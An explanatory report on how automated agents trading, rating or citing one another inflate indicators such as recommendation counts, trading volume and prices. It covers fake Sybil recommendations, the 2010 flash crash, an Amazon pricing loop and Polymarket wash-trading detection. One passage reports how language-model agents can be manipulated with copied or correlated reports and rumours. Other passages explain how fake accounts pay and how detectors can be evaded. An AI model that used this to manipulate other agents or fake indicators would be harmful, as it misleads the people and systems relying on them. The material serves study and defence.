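# Circular activity among automated agents and the signals it corrupts

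## What circular machine activity is and why it misleads

Circular machine activity occurs when computer programs trade with, rate, cite, play or read one another, which raises a number that others take as a sign of human interest or independent judgement. The number may be a trading volume, a star rating, a follower count or a citation total. It rises even though no more people want the product and nobody has learned anything new about it.

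An *indicator* is a count or score that people or programs use as evidence of something they cannot see directly. A *reader* is anyone or anything that acts on an indicator, including a person, an investor, a ranking system, a purchasing program or a model in training. An *automated agent* is any program that acts without a person approving each step, from a ten-line script to a system built on a large language model. *Circular activity* is action by automated agents on one another that raises an indicator without adding independent demand, judgement or information.

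A lot of traffic between machines falls outside that definition. If a farmer tells a purchasing agent to buy a frost forecast, and the agent buys it from another program, the sale reflects real demand because a person wanted the forecast, even though two programs carried out the sale.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. An online directory lists weather-forecast services that programs can subscribe to, and shows how many recommendations each service has from its users. Most subscribers are automated agents working for farms, shops and event organisers, and they tend to pick services near the top of the list. One of the services is called Brolly.

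### The loop

Circular activity runs in four steps.

1. Automated agents act on one another. Brolly's owner runs 1,000 accounts, each of which subscribes to Brolly for a minute and then recommends it.
2. A counter records the actions. The directory adds 1,000 to Brolly's total.
3. A reader takes the count for independent demand or judgement. A farm's purchasing agent sorts the list and treats Brolly as a service that a thousand customers tried and liked.
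4. The reader's response rewards more activity. The agent subscribes, Brolly earns a fee, and the owner has both the money and a reason to add another 1,000.

The count of 1,000 recommendations at step 2 is accurate, so an audit of the counter would find nothing wrong. The error is in what the reader infers from that count at step 3.

Brolly's owner built this loop on purpose, but a similar one can form without anybody intending it. Suppose a single blogger tests Brolly for a week and posts a favourable note. Four hundred honest agents, each with a different owner, search for a forecast service, find the note, subscribe, and leave a recommendation because they are configured to. Later agents find both the note and the recommendations, and add their own. All of these recommendations are based on one week of testing. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in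 open channel* (2026) describes how this happens among language-model agents that pass summaries to each other. The agents can still see that others agree, but not that the agreement comes from a common source, and a connection that one agent only inferred can later be presented as a verified conclusion. When the agents in that work shared one feed, they accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the answers.

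A closed loop differs from ordinary spam because the results of the activity come back as inputs. Recommendations bring subscribers, and subscribers bring money or further recommendations. If the readers are programs too, all four steps can run with nobody watching. By contrast, a spam program that mails a million advertisements for Brolly only sends messages out to get a few replies. Recipients see no count of those replies, so one person's reply does nothing to persuade the next.

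### Why copies mislead

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a report ought to count. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use it in its odds form, which for Brolly reads:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if Brolly is accurate ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

If a service is as likely to be accurate as inaccurate, and an honest tester is twice as likely to recommend an accurate service as an inaccurate one, then one recommendation raises the odds that the service is accurate to 2 to 1. If ten testers each ran their own trial and recommended it, each recommendation would double the odds, bringing them to 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

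Now suppose nine of the ten recommendations are copies of the first. The first still doubles the odds. Once it existed, each copy would have appeared whether or not Brolly is accurate, so each copy's ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. The odds stay at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, although the directory page looks exactly as it did before.

Testers are "independent" here if they do not tend to make the same mistakes, and their ratios can then be multiplied. Ten good testers will often agree because they are looking at the same service, and that does no harm.

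In general, even a careful reader cannot tell copies from independent reports by studying them. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with two favourable reports from sources that are each right 70% of the time. The probability that the reports are right is 70% if the second copies the first, but about 84.5% if the two are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

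Similar wording is a clue to copying, but a poor one when someone controls the wording. Bara tested a method that groups reports by how similar their text is and counts each group as one source. Rephrasing the reports changed the inferred number of sources by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number from one to four changed it by 0.04. Bara chose phrasings that would make the wording a misleading guide to origin, so the experiment shows that such a method can fail badly, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

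People often make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as treating agreement between sources as independent corroboration, and cites several experiments, including one that Enke and Zimmermann published in 2019.

Some language models also mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. With one supporting news report, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and the somewhat larger phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Acceptance fell back to 44% and 50% with ten reprints, so the small models were not simply counting reports. A note explaining that the three reports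 were reprints of a single wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, accepted 64% of the claims with one report and none when the note was included. The weakness is therefore not universal, but Gemini needed to be told where the reports came from.

### What a crowd of related reports is worth

Most real reports fall somewhere between pure copies and fully independent accounts. A footnote in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. He would learn a little more from two different newspapers that drew on one wire report, and more still from two newspapers with their own reporters.

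A formula from survey sampling puts a number on the cases in between. Suppose 1,000 agents really do test Brolly, each on its own farm, but all of them check the forecasts against the same public weather station. Each agent makes its own slips, and the station's error runs through every report. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Then n reports carry as much information as this many independent ones:

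effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for yes-or-no votes. If each report has error variance v, the variance of the average of n reports is the sum of n terms of size v and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, divided by n², which equals v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent reports has variance v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

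| Reports | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

In Bara's version of the model, r is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source. When r is 0.1, a thousand reports are worth about ten independent ones, and a hundred are worth almost as many. The ceiling is 1/r, however many reports are added, because averaging cancels the agents' separate errors but not the weather station's error. A reader who ignored the shared error and doubled the odds for each of a thousand reports would arrive at odds with 302 digits.

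Bara also measured the damage by having a small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. Bara pooled the estimates as if they were independent and computed intervals that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings from 16 separate memos, they contained it about 93% of the time.

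*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents with different owners can share errors because they share a model, a body of documents or a tool. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine now-superseded language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would almost always have been right. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of 21 judge configurations, which was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors there correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different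 families, so mixing families helps, but not enormously.

The formula is exact only when every report has the same variance and every pair of reports has the same correlation. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that it carries over to the weight of evidence in Bayes' rule only on average, and only for normally distributed errors with a known pattern of correlation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact answers for a yes-or-no case. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are close but somewhat too high.

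The same work shows that a common remedy, telling a model to count each source once, can overcorrect. When three reports carried the same source label but erred independently, this instruction moved Claude Opus 5.5's answers further from the correct probability because it discarded real evidence.

### One party, many names

Brolly's owner needed a thousand accounts that looked like a thousand customers. Accounts or wallets that one party controls but presents as separate parties are called *Sybil identities*. The term comes from computer security. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, examined peer-to-peer networks, which guard against bad participants by giving the same job to several machines. This protection fails if one operator controls all of those machines.

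Douceur distinguished the entity, the actual participant, from the identity, which is all that other participants see, and asked how a network could tie identities to entities without a central authority. One option is to require every newcomer to prove it has resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 participants. If the checks do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same hardware to create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails in a similar way. If the directory admits any account that five existing accounts endorse, Brolly's owner needs to get only five accounts in, and those can endorse the rest. Douceur concluded that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under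 conditions that no large network could meet.

Later systems have tried to tie influence to something scarce. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that scarcity alone does not make the price of influence rise in proportion to its amount, because copying, delegating or pooling some resources makes each further unit cheaper.

Even perfect identity checks would solve only half of the problem. They would block the owner's thousand accounts but still admit the four hundred honest agents that had all read one blogger's note. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to what the reader already has, regardless of who sent it.

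### When manufacture pays

Before the directory ranked services by recommendations, nobody had much reason to fake one, and the count probably tracked accuracy tolerably well. The ranking gave people a reason to fake them. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed what is now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The *Goodhart effect* is an indicator's loss of meaning once people are rewarded for raising it. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the failures the law covers into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Brolly's owner is an example of the adversarial kind, in which other parties game the chosen measure.

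Suppose 60% of accurate services get more than 1,000 recommendations and only 3% of inaccurate ones do. By Bayes' rule, passing that mark multiplies the odds that a service is accurate by 20. Once inaccurate services can buy recommendations and 60% of them pass too, the multiplier falls to 1 and the mark is no longer evidence of accuracy. Kamitani and Shirakawa's central point is that the strength of a convincing sign depends mostly on how rarely it appears when the claim is false. Accurate services also lose, because their honest totals no longer persuade anyone.

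Whether an owner will bother comes down to a comparison. Manufacture pays when

reward per unit > cost per unit + expected penalty per unit

where the expected penalty is the chance of detection times the loss that follows. The cost per unit is the indicator's *manufacturing cost*, and it can be very low. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what it costs to verify fake accounts on more than 500 platforms, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reported prices from 8 cents.

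Suppose Brolly's owner pays a total of 10 cents for each account and its recommendation. The directory catches one in twenty of these accounts and keeps a $4 deposit each time, so the expected penalty is 20 cents per account. If each recommendation brings in 50 cents of new subscriptions, the owner makes 20 cents on each and keeps going. If the directory caught one in eight, the expected penalty would be 50 cents and the owner would lose 10 cents on each.

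The reward is seldom the same for every unit. The recommendation that lifts Brolly from second place to first may be worth hundreds of dollars and the next one nothing, so fakes should cluster just above the threshold readers use. Because readers set that threshold, they have some control over the left-hand side of the inequality. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) examines a related problem for algorithms that score people or firms on data they can pay to alter. A statistician who tunes the algorithm while ignoring the cost of that manipulation ends up with a worse rule for society, even if it fitted the old data best.

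## Trading and pricing programs that react to each other

Programs can also distort a number without anyone intending it. This happened in the US futures market on 6 May 2010 and on Amazon in April 2011. In both cases, each program followed a simple rule that depended on a figure other programs were producing at the same time.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what traders now call the flash crash. The fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, which trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a joint report later that year. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*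 (2010) reproduces a summary of the report, with times in Eastern Time.

News about Greece's debts had unsettled traders all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a further fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. When the company had last made a sale of this size, it had used a mixture of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

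Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The fund's program counted these trades like any others, so its quota rose, and it sent more orders before longer-term buyers had absorbed the earlier ones. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

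By then too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and the high-frequency traders began passing them rapidly to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this "hot potato" volume. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

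The disruption in individual shares lasted longer. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply, and some sell orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 level, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

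### When a volume rule runs away

Some simple arithmetic shows how a rule like the fund's can feed itself. Suppose other people's business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract that the fund sells goes through k trades, including the fund's own sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. If all k trades happen within the minute, then

fund's sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + k × fund's sales this minute)

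As long as 0.09k is less than 1, the fund's sales settle at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09k) contracts a minute. With B at 10,000, that is 989 if each contract goes straight to a lasting buyer (k = 1), 1,636 if k is 5, and 9,000 if k is 10. If k is above 1/0.09, or about 11, the sales grow every minute until the order is finished.

In real trading, k changes from minute to minute and a lower price should attract buyers. But the model shows why a limit of 9% of volume is less cautious than it sounds, because it restrains the fund only if the other 91% doesn't depend on what the fund does.

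### The dispute over the cause

Economists and traders still disagree about how much of the crash the fund's program explains. CME Group (2010) defended its customer's trades the day after the regulators published their report. The fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and it made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. It did more than half of its selling while the price was rising.

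The two percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the total volume they use includes the hot-potato trades. The regulators also did a separate count of only the investors who were building up or running down a position. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, the sellers among these investors sold over 80,000 contracts net and the buyers took about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 sales in that time were more than 40% of the net selling, and larger than the whole shortfall of 30,000. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* similarly argues that seemingly small imbalances are exceptional, and big enough to cause a crash, when time is measured by the market's pace of trading instead of by the clock. CME's remaining point is stronger. The fund sold some 40,000 contracts after the low without stopping the recovery, so its selling was not enough to sink the price when there were willing buyers.

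The high-frequency traders' part is clearer because the exchange recorded which account made each trade. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. Those 16 made almost a third of the day's trades by volume but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts between them. The study concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, because after buying from the fund for a few minutes they began selling in competition with it.

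The high-frequency traders did not change their habits as prices fell on 6 May. In the final version of their study, which the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with price changes over the preceding 20 seconds. During the fall, the relationship was statistically almost the same as on the three days before, but it changed for slower market makers. Kirilenko and colleagues are also more careful about blame in this version, writing only that the high-frequency traders' sale of 2,000 contracts "coincided with" further price falls.

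The regulators' report and this study are not independent findings. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the report drew partly on their preliminary analysis, and all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Eric Hunsader, the founder of the market-data firm Nanex, rejected the official account. In The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* he said that the fund's program did take price into account, and that it was the high-frequency traders who dumped contracts without regard to price. In Euromoney's *Securities trading* he called the fund's program a red herring and blamed a single trader who had bought 3,000 of its contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, which exhausted all ten visible levels of buy orders. Nanex also argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately. That appears to be wrong, because Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained trading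 data from Waddell & Reed itself, found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. The other half were limit orders, which specify a price, so Hunsader may have been partly right that the program took price into account.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point to a different weakness, with evidence suggesting that arbitrage between E-minis and stocks broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis when they are cheap and sell the matching shares, which lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in the much larger stock market. Without that arbitrage, the seller has only the local buyers.

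Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell) millisecond by millisecond. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. They were much more sceptical of the US government's 2015 allegation that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders without intending to let them go through. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but at prices well away from the market, and Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between such distant orders and later prices.

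Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, reached the public data feed later and later from the moment the crash began. When the delay hit 90 seconds, the feed started to label the trades as late, and prices turned up immediately afterwards. The upturn also came just after the five-second halt, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the two brought buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the delays had helped to cause the crash or were a symptom of it. The regulators did not think that delays were the main cause.

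The fund's order was probably an important part of the crash, but a crash can happen without such an order. *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs* cites a 2018 working paper by Bellia and colleagues, which found that high-frequency traders set off about 70% of 65 flash crashes in French shares.

### What the volume failed to measure

Whoever started the crash, trading volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb. Volume is often a reasonable guide because busy markets tend to have many buyers, but it counts all trades, and the fund needed buyers who would keep what they bought. At the height of the hot-potato trading, about 55,000 contracts changed hands in 14 seconds, but standing orders to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 at the end. Euromoney quoted Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, as saying that the order needed buyers willing to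 hold the position "for more than a few seconds".

Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told the same magazine that back-and-forth trading gives "an illusion of a liquid market". He blamed the rebates that exchanges pay traders for posting orders that others trade against. These rebates can make it profitable to pass contracts around without wanting to own them. The traders need not be trying to inflate the volume, as some do on crypto exchanges.

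A more careful program could have done somewhat better with public data. CME publishes the size and price of standing orders near the current price, and these orders had shrunk by more than half before the fund began selling. But CME does not publish who is trading, so an outsider could not have seen that the high-frequency traders had traded 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200. Standing orders can also mislead, because a spoofer can post them and then cancel them.

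### The $23.7 million book

The second loop was much simpler. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in an April 2011 blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory wanted a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping, according to the post as quoted in *The 23 Million Book* (2011).

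Eisen watched the two new copies from 8 to 18 April and worked out the sellers' pricing rules, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) identifies the cheaper seller as "profnath" and the more expensive one as "bordeebook".

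Either rule makes sense if a person is setting the other price. Profnath wanted to be just below the competition. According to AskWoody, Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book. It had a good sales record, so it could hope to attract a buyer at a higher price, then buy profnath's copy and resell it.

When both rules run together, each full round multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.2684

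or an increase of nearly 27%. The table starts from an invented price of $100, because the loop had been running for some time before Eisen saw it.

| Full rounds | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $127 |
| 10 | $1,078 | $1,370 |
| 20 | $11,623 | $14,768 |
| 30 | $125,313 | $159,221 |
| 40 | $1,351,015 | $1,716,586 |
| 50 | $14,565,495 | $18,506,772 |

The actual prices fit this well. When profnath's price was $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gave about $2,198,179. Ten more rounds bring that to within $250 of the peak price of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. If the first price dates from the start of the ten days Eisen spent watching, each seller was updating its price about once a day.

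The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers exceeded 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would also have raised prices, only more slowly. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's margin, the prices would have fallen towards zero.

A price usually reflects what buyers will pay, because a seller who asks too much loses sales and has to lower it. These two rules ignored sales and set each price as a fixed multiple of the other. Together, the two prices therefore gave no more information about the book than one of them did, and after enough rounds they gave almost none. The used prices on the same page were better evidence of what buyers would pay. The cheapest used copy cost about 1/49,000 as much as the cheapest new one.

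The loop stopped when profnath noticed it. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price. Bordeebook's rule had not changed, and its price looked sensible only because somebody had corrected the price it was based on.

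## Wash trading on crypto exchanges and prediction markets

The high-frequency traders of 2010 inflated volume as a side effect of offloading unwanted contracts, but other traders inflate it on purpose. A *wash trade* adds to recorded volume without really changing anyone's market position, usually because one party controls both the buying and selling accounts. The US Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 prohibits wash trades, but the ban is hard to enforce on crypto exchanges where anyone can open an account without showing identification.

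Much of the detailed evidence comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events with a digital currency whose units are each worth one dollar. Each question has Yes and No shares. A winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing, so a Yes price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. Every trade goes onto a public blockchain, a shared ledger that shows which accounts, or *wallets*, bought and sold. The ledger does not show who owns the wallets, and one person can own thousands.

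### How wallets create volume

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. One of their examples is a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in 2024. On 16 November, a wallet named MAY20 bought 7,291 Yes shares at 1.7 cents while another, MAY175, bought 7,291 No shares at 98.3 cents. Polymarket creates a new pair of shares whenever a Yes buyer and a No buyer together pay $1, so the two wallets needed no outside seller. MAY175 then sold its No shares to a third wallet, MAY176, which sold them back at the same price. MAY175 and MAY176 made 90 such trades in half an hour. They stopped after an outsider's order happened to match one of theirs, then sold what they held.

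Those 90 trades required about $14,500 across the three wallets and added about $645,000 to the market's volume. Together the wallets accounted for 57% of all shares traded on that question.

Wash trading is even cheaper when shares are nearly worthless. Polymarket counts volume in shares but displays the number with a dollar sign, so a share that costs a tenth of a cent adds "$1" to the displayed total. As of October 2025, the fifth-largest market in the site's history was on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election. Traders had exchanged 326.5 million shares in it for only $2.6 million.

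Wash traders run a small risk because outsiders sometimes intercept their orders and leave them with an unwanted position. The losses are tiny compared with the volume. One network of 1,028 wallets traded shares worth $407 million and lost $511 in total, or about $1.26 per million dollars of volume.

### Who reads volume, and what pays for faking it

Polymarket's home page by default lists markets in order of their volume over the previous 24 hours, so a wash trader can push a question to the top. Investors and new users also treat volume as a measure of how fast a platform is growing. The exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange announced an investment of up to $2 billion in Polymarket shortly before the Columbia University team first published its wash-trading study in November 2025 (Beyoud, 2025, *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*). Even 90 trades between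 two wallets with one owner add no opinions to the price, but people who follow the odds often take heavy volume as a sign that a large crowd stands behind it.

Polymarket's wash traders were probably hoping mainly for a token that the company had not yet issued. Crypto companies often give new tokens to their most active early users, a practice called an airdrop. Polymarket's founder had hinted at a token, and in October 2025 its marketing chief confirmed that one would follow the company's return to the US market. Allen Sirolly told Beyoud that genuine trading tended to peak with news about the events being bet on, whereas wash trading was more likely to peak with rumours about the token.

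Polymarket also charged no trading fees at the time and did not check its customers' identities. In the inequality at the start of this report, the reward was uncertain but potentially large, the cost per unit was close to zero, and the penalty was slight because anyone who lost a wallet could open another. The Columbia team did not suggest that Polymarket itself was behind the trades.

*Centralised* exchanges, which keep customers' trades on their own private books, are themselves suspected of wash trading. Websites rank these exchanges by volume, and a high rank attracts customers. Cong, Li, Tang and Yang conjectured in 2023 that exchanges inflate their own volume to climb the rankings, according to Sirolly and colleagues. Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti later found that estimates of wash trading are higher where exchanges face more competition. That fits the conjecture, although customers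 could also be faking trades.

### Tests on trade sizes

Centralised exchanges rarely publish who traded with whom. Outsiders see each trade's size, price and time, so they have to look for statistical signs that a program invented some of the trades. Cong and colleagues compared regulated and unregulated exchanges on three such signs.

The first is Benford's law. When numbers range over several orders of magnitude, their first digits are usually uneven, and the digit d comes first with a frequency of about

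log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of trade sizes would start with 1 and less than 5% with 9. A program that picks trade sizes evenly between 100 and 999 would produce each first digit about 11% of the time.

Another sign is whether trade sizes cluster at round numbers. People like to trade amounts such as half a bitcoin or ten bitcoins, so genuine data have spikes at those sizes that are missing when a program picks sizes at random.

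Cong and colleagues also looked at the *tail exponent*, which measures how quickly large trades become rare. In many markets, the number of trades above size s falls roughly in proportion to s^−α, with α typically between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5, there are about 2.8 times as many trades above 10 bitcoins as above 20. A program that never exceeds a set size makes the number of large trades fall faster than that.

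A researcher needs a benchmark to estimate the amount of wash trading from such a discrepancy. Suppose a regulated exchange has two trades of odd sizes for every trade of a round size, and an unregulated exchange has eight. If genuine customers behave the same way on both, three of every nine trades on the unregulated exchange are genuine and the other six, or 67% of the total, are excess. Cong and colleagues used the discrepancies they found to estimate that wash trades averaged more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges.

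The whole estimate depends on that assumption. Customers of unregulated exchanges may trade differently, for example because more of them use programs. The tests also cannot identify individual fake trades. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) reports the same limitation in its own statistical method and notes that identifying individual wash trades would require account-level or order-book records. A wash trader who knows Benford's law can also draw trade sizes from a list of real ones to evade the tests.

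After the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox collapsed, its leaked internal records gave researchers a rare chance to check such statistical tests against known wash trades. Aloosh and Li found trades in the records in which the buyer and the seller were the same account, and used them as ground truth for the tests. These trades made up 1.4% of the exchange's bitcoin volume from 2011 to 2013. However, they are the crudest kind of wash trade, and Polymarket has blocked them since April 2023.

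### Matching closed cycles

On a blockchain, researchers can follow shares or tokens from wallet to wallet. If A sells ten tokens to B, B sells ten to C and C sells ten back to A, the ledger shows 30 tokens of volume, but nobody's holdings have changed.

Victor and Weintraud built a detector around this idea in 2021 and applied it to two exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain. It first looks for groups of wallets in which a chain of sales leads from any member to any other, and keeps the groups that occur unusually often. It then searches each group's trades within a fixed period for a set that returns every wallet to its starting balance, to within 1% of the average trade size.

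A match is fairly strong evidence, since honest traders seldom all return to their starting positions. But the method misses any scheme in which the traders don't all return to them. In one of Sirolly and colleagues' examples, a wallet bought 95 No shares from an outsider on a question about US job growth. The shares passed through a chain of 985 trades among 16 wallets, and the last wallet sold them back to the market. An interception, like the one in Pennsylvania, also breaks a cycle.

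Evidence from meme coins, tokens that trade mostly on jokes and publicity, also suggests that circular trading is only a small part of wash trading. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found strong evidence of wash trading in 282 of 377 suspected tokens. Of the confirmed events, 75% were caught only by a test for traders who bought and sold without taking on market risk, and 4% only by a test for circular volume.

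### The Columbia network score

Sirolly and colleagues dropped the requirement that trades form a cycle. Their method assumes that wash traders close their positions so that they can reuse the money, and that they trade mostly with other wallets that do the same. Closing a position is not suspicious by itself, since the high-frequency traders in the 2010 crash did it all day.

Each wallet starts with a score, x0, for how regularly it closes its positions. The score is the share of the wallet's trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when it falls to 0.5% or less of its previous peak. If a wallet did 70% of its trading in markets where it closed a position and 30% in markets where it bought shares and kept them, its x0 is 0.7.

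B is a table of who trades with whom. Each row belongs to one wallet and lists the fraction of its trading that it did with each counterparty. Multiplying B by the list of scores, x, therefore gives the average score of each wallet's counterparties, weighted by how much it traded with them. The final scores satisfy

x = (x0 + Bx) / 2

so half of a wallet's score comes from its own behaviour and half from the company it keeps.

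Suppose two wallets always close their positions and trade only with each other. Their scores, a and b, satisfy

a = (1 + b) / 2 and b = (1 + a) / 2

and the only solution is a = b = 1.

Now take an honest market maker, a firm that earns money by always offering both to buy and to sell. It buys shares from some customers, sells them to others and always closes its position, so its x0 is 1. Its customers each trade once, only with the market maker, and keep what they have, so their x0 is 0. The market maker's score m and the customers' score c satisfy

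m = (1 + c) / 2 and c = (0 + m) / 2

which gives m = 2/3 and c = 1/3. The market maker closes as reliably as the wash traders do, but its customers pull its score down.

A computer starts from x0 and applies the formula repeatedly. The market maker's score goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and settles at 0.667, while the customers' score goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and settles at 0.333. On the Polymarket data, the scores settled after 12 rounds. The final score gives a weight of 1/2 to the wallet's own behaviour, 1/4 to its counterparties', 1/8 to their counterparties', and so on. A wallet therefore scores near 1 only if it and the wallets connected to it through trades close their positions.

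An occasional interception has little effect on the method. If the wallets in a cluster always close their positions and do 95% of their trading with one another, and the outsiders they trade with score 0.3, each wallet still scores about 0.97.

In the last step, the program flags a trade as a likely wash trade if both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets separately for each market. It tries thresholds between 0.8 and 0.99 and picks the one at which the flagged wallets do the smallest share of their trading in that market with unflagged wallets. In the Pennsylvania market, it picked about 0.92, and that share was only 2%. If the share is more than 10% at every threshold, the program flags nothing in that market.

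### What the score found on Polymarket

The method flagged as wash trading 24.2% of the 29 billion shares traded on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025. The flagged portion of weekly volume rose from mid-2024 to a peak near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back at about 20% in early October. For 14% of the 1.26 million wallets, more than half of the trading looked like wash trading.

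Over the whole period, the method flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in other political markets and 3% in markets on cryptocurrency prices. In single weeks, it flagged up to 95% of election volume and 90% of sports volume. Yet more than 90% of individual markets had no flagged trades.

These figures depend somewhat on the settings. A fixed threshold of 0.99 flags 18.0% of all shares, and a threshold of 0.9 flags 29.2%. All of these percentages are based on the number of shares rather than their dollar value, so a few thousand dollars spent on penny shares can count as much as millions spent on serious bets.

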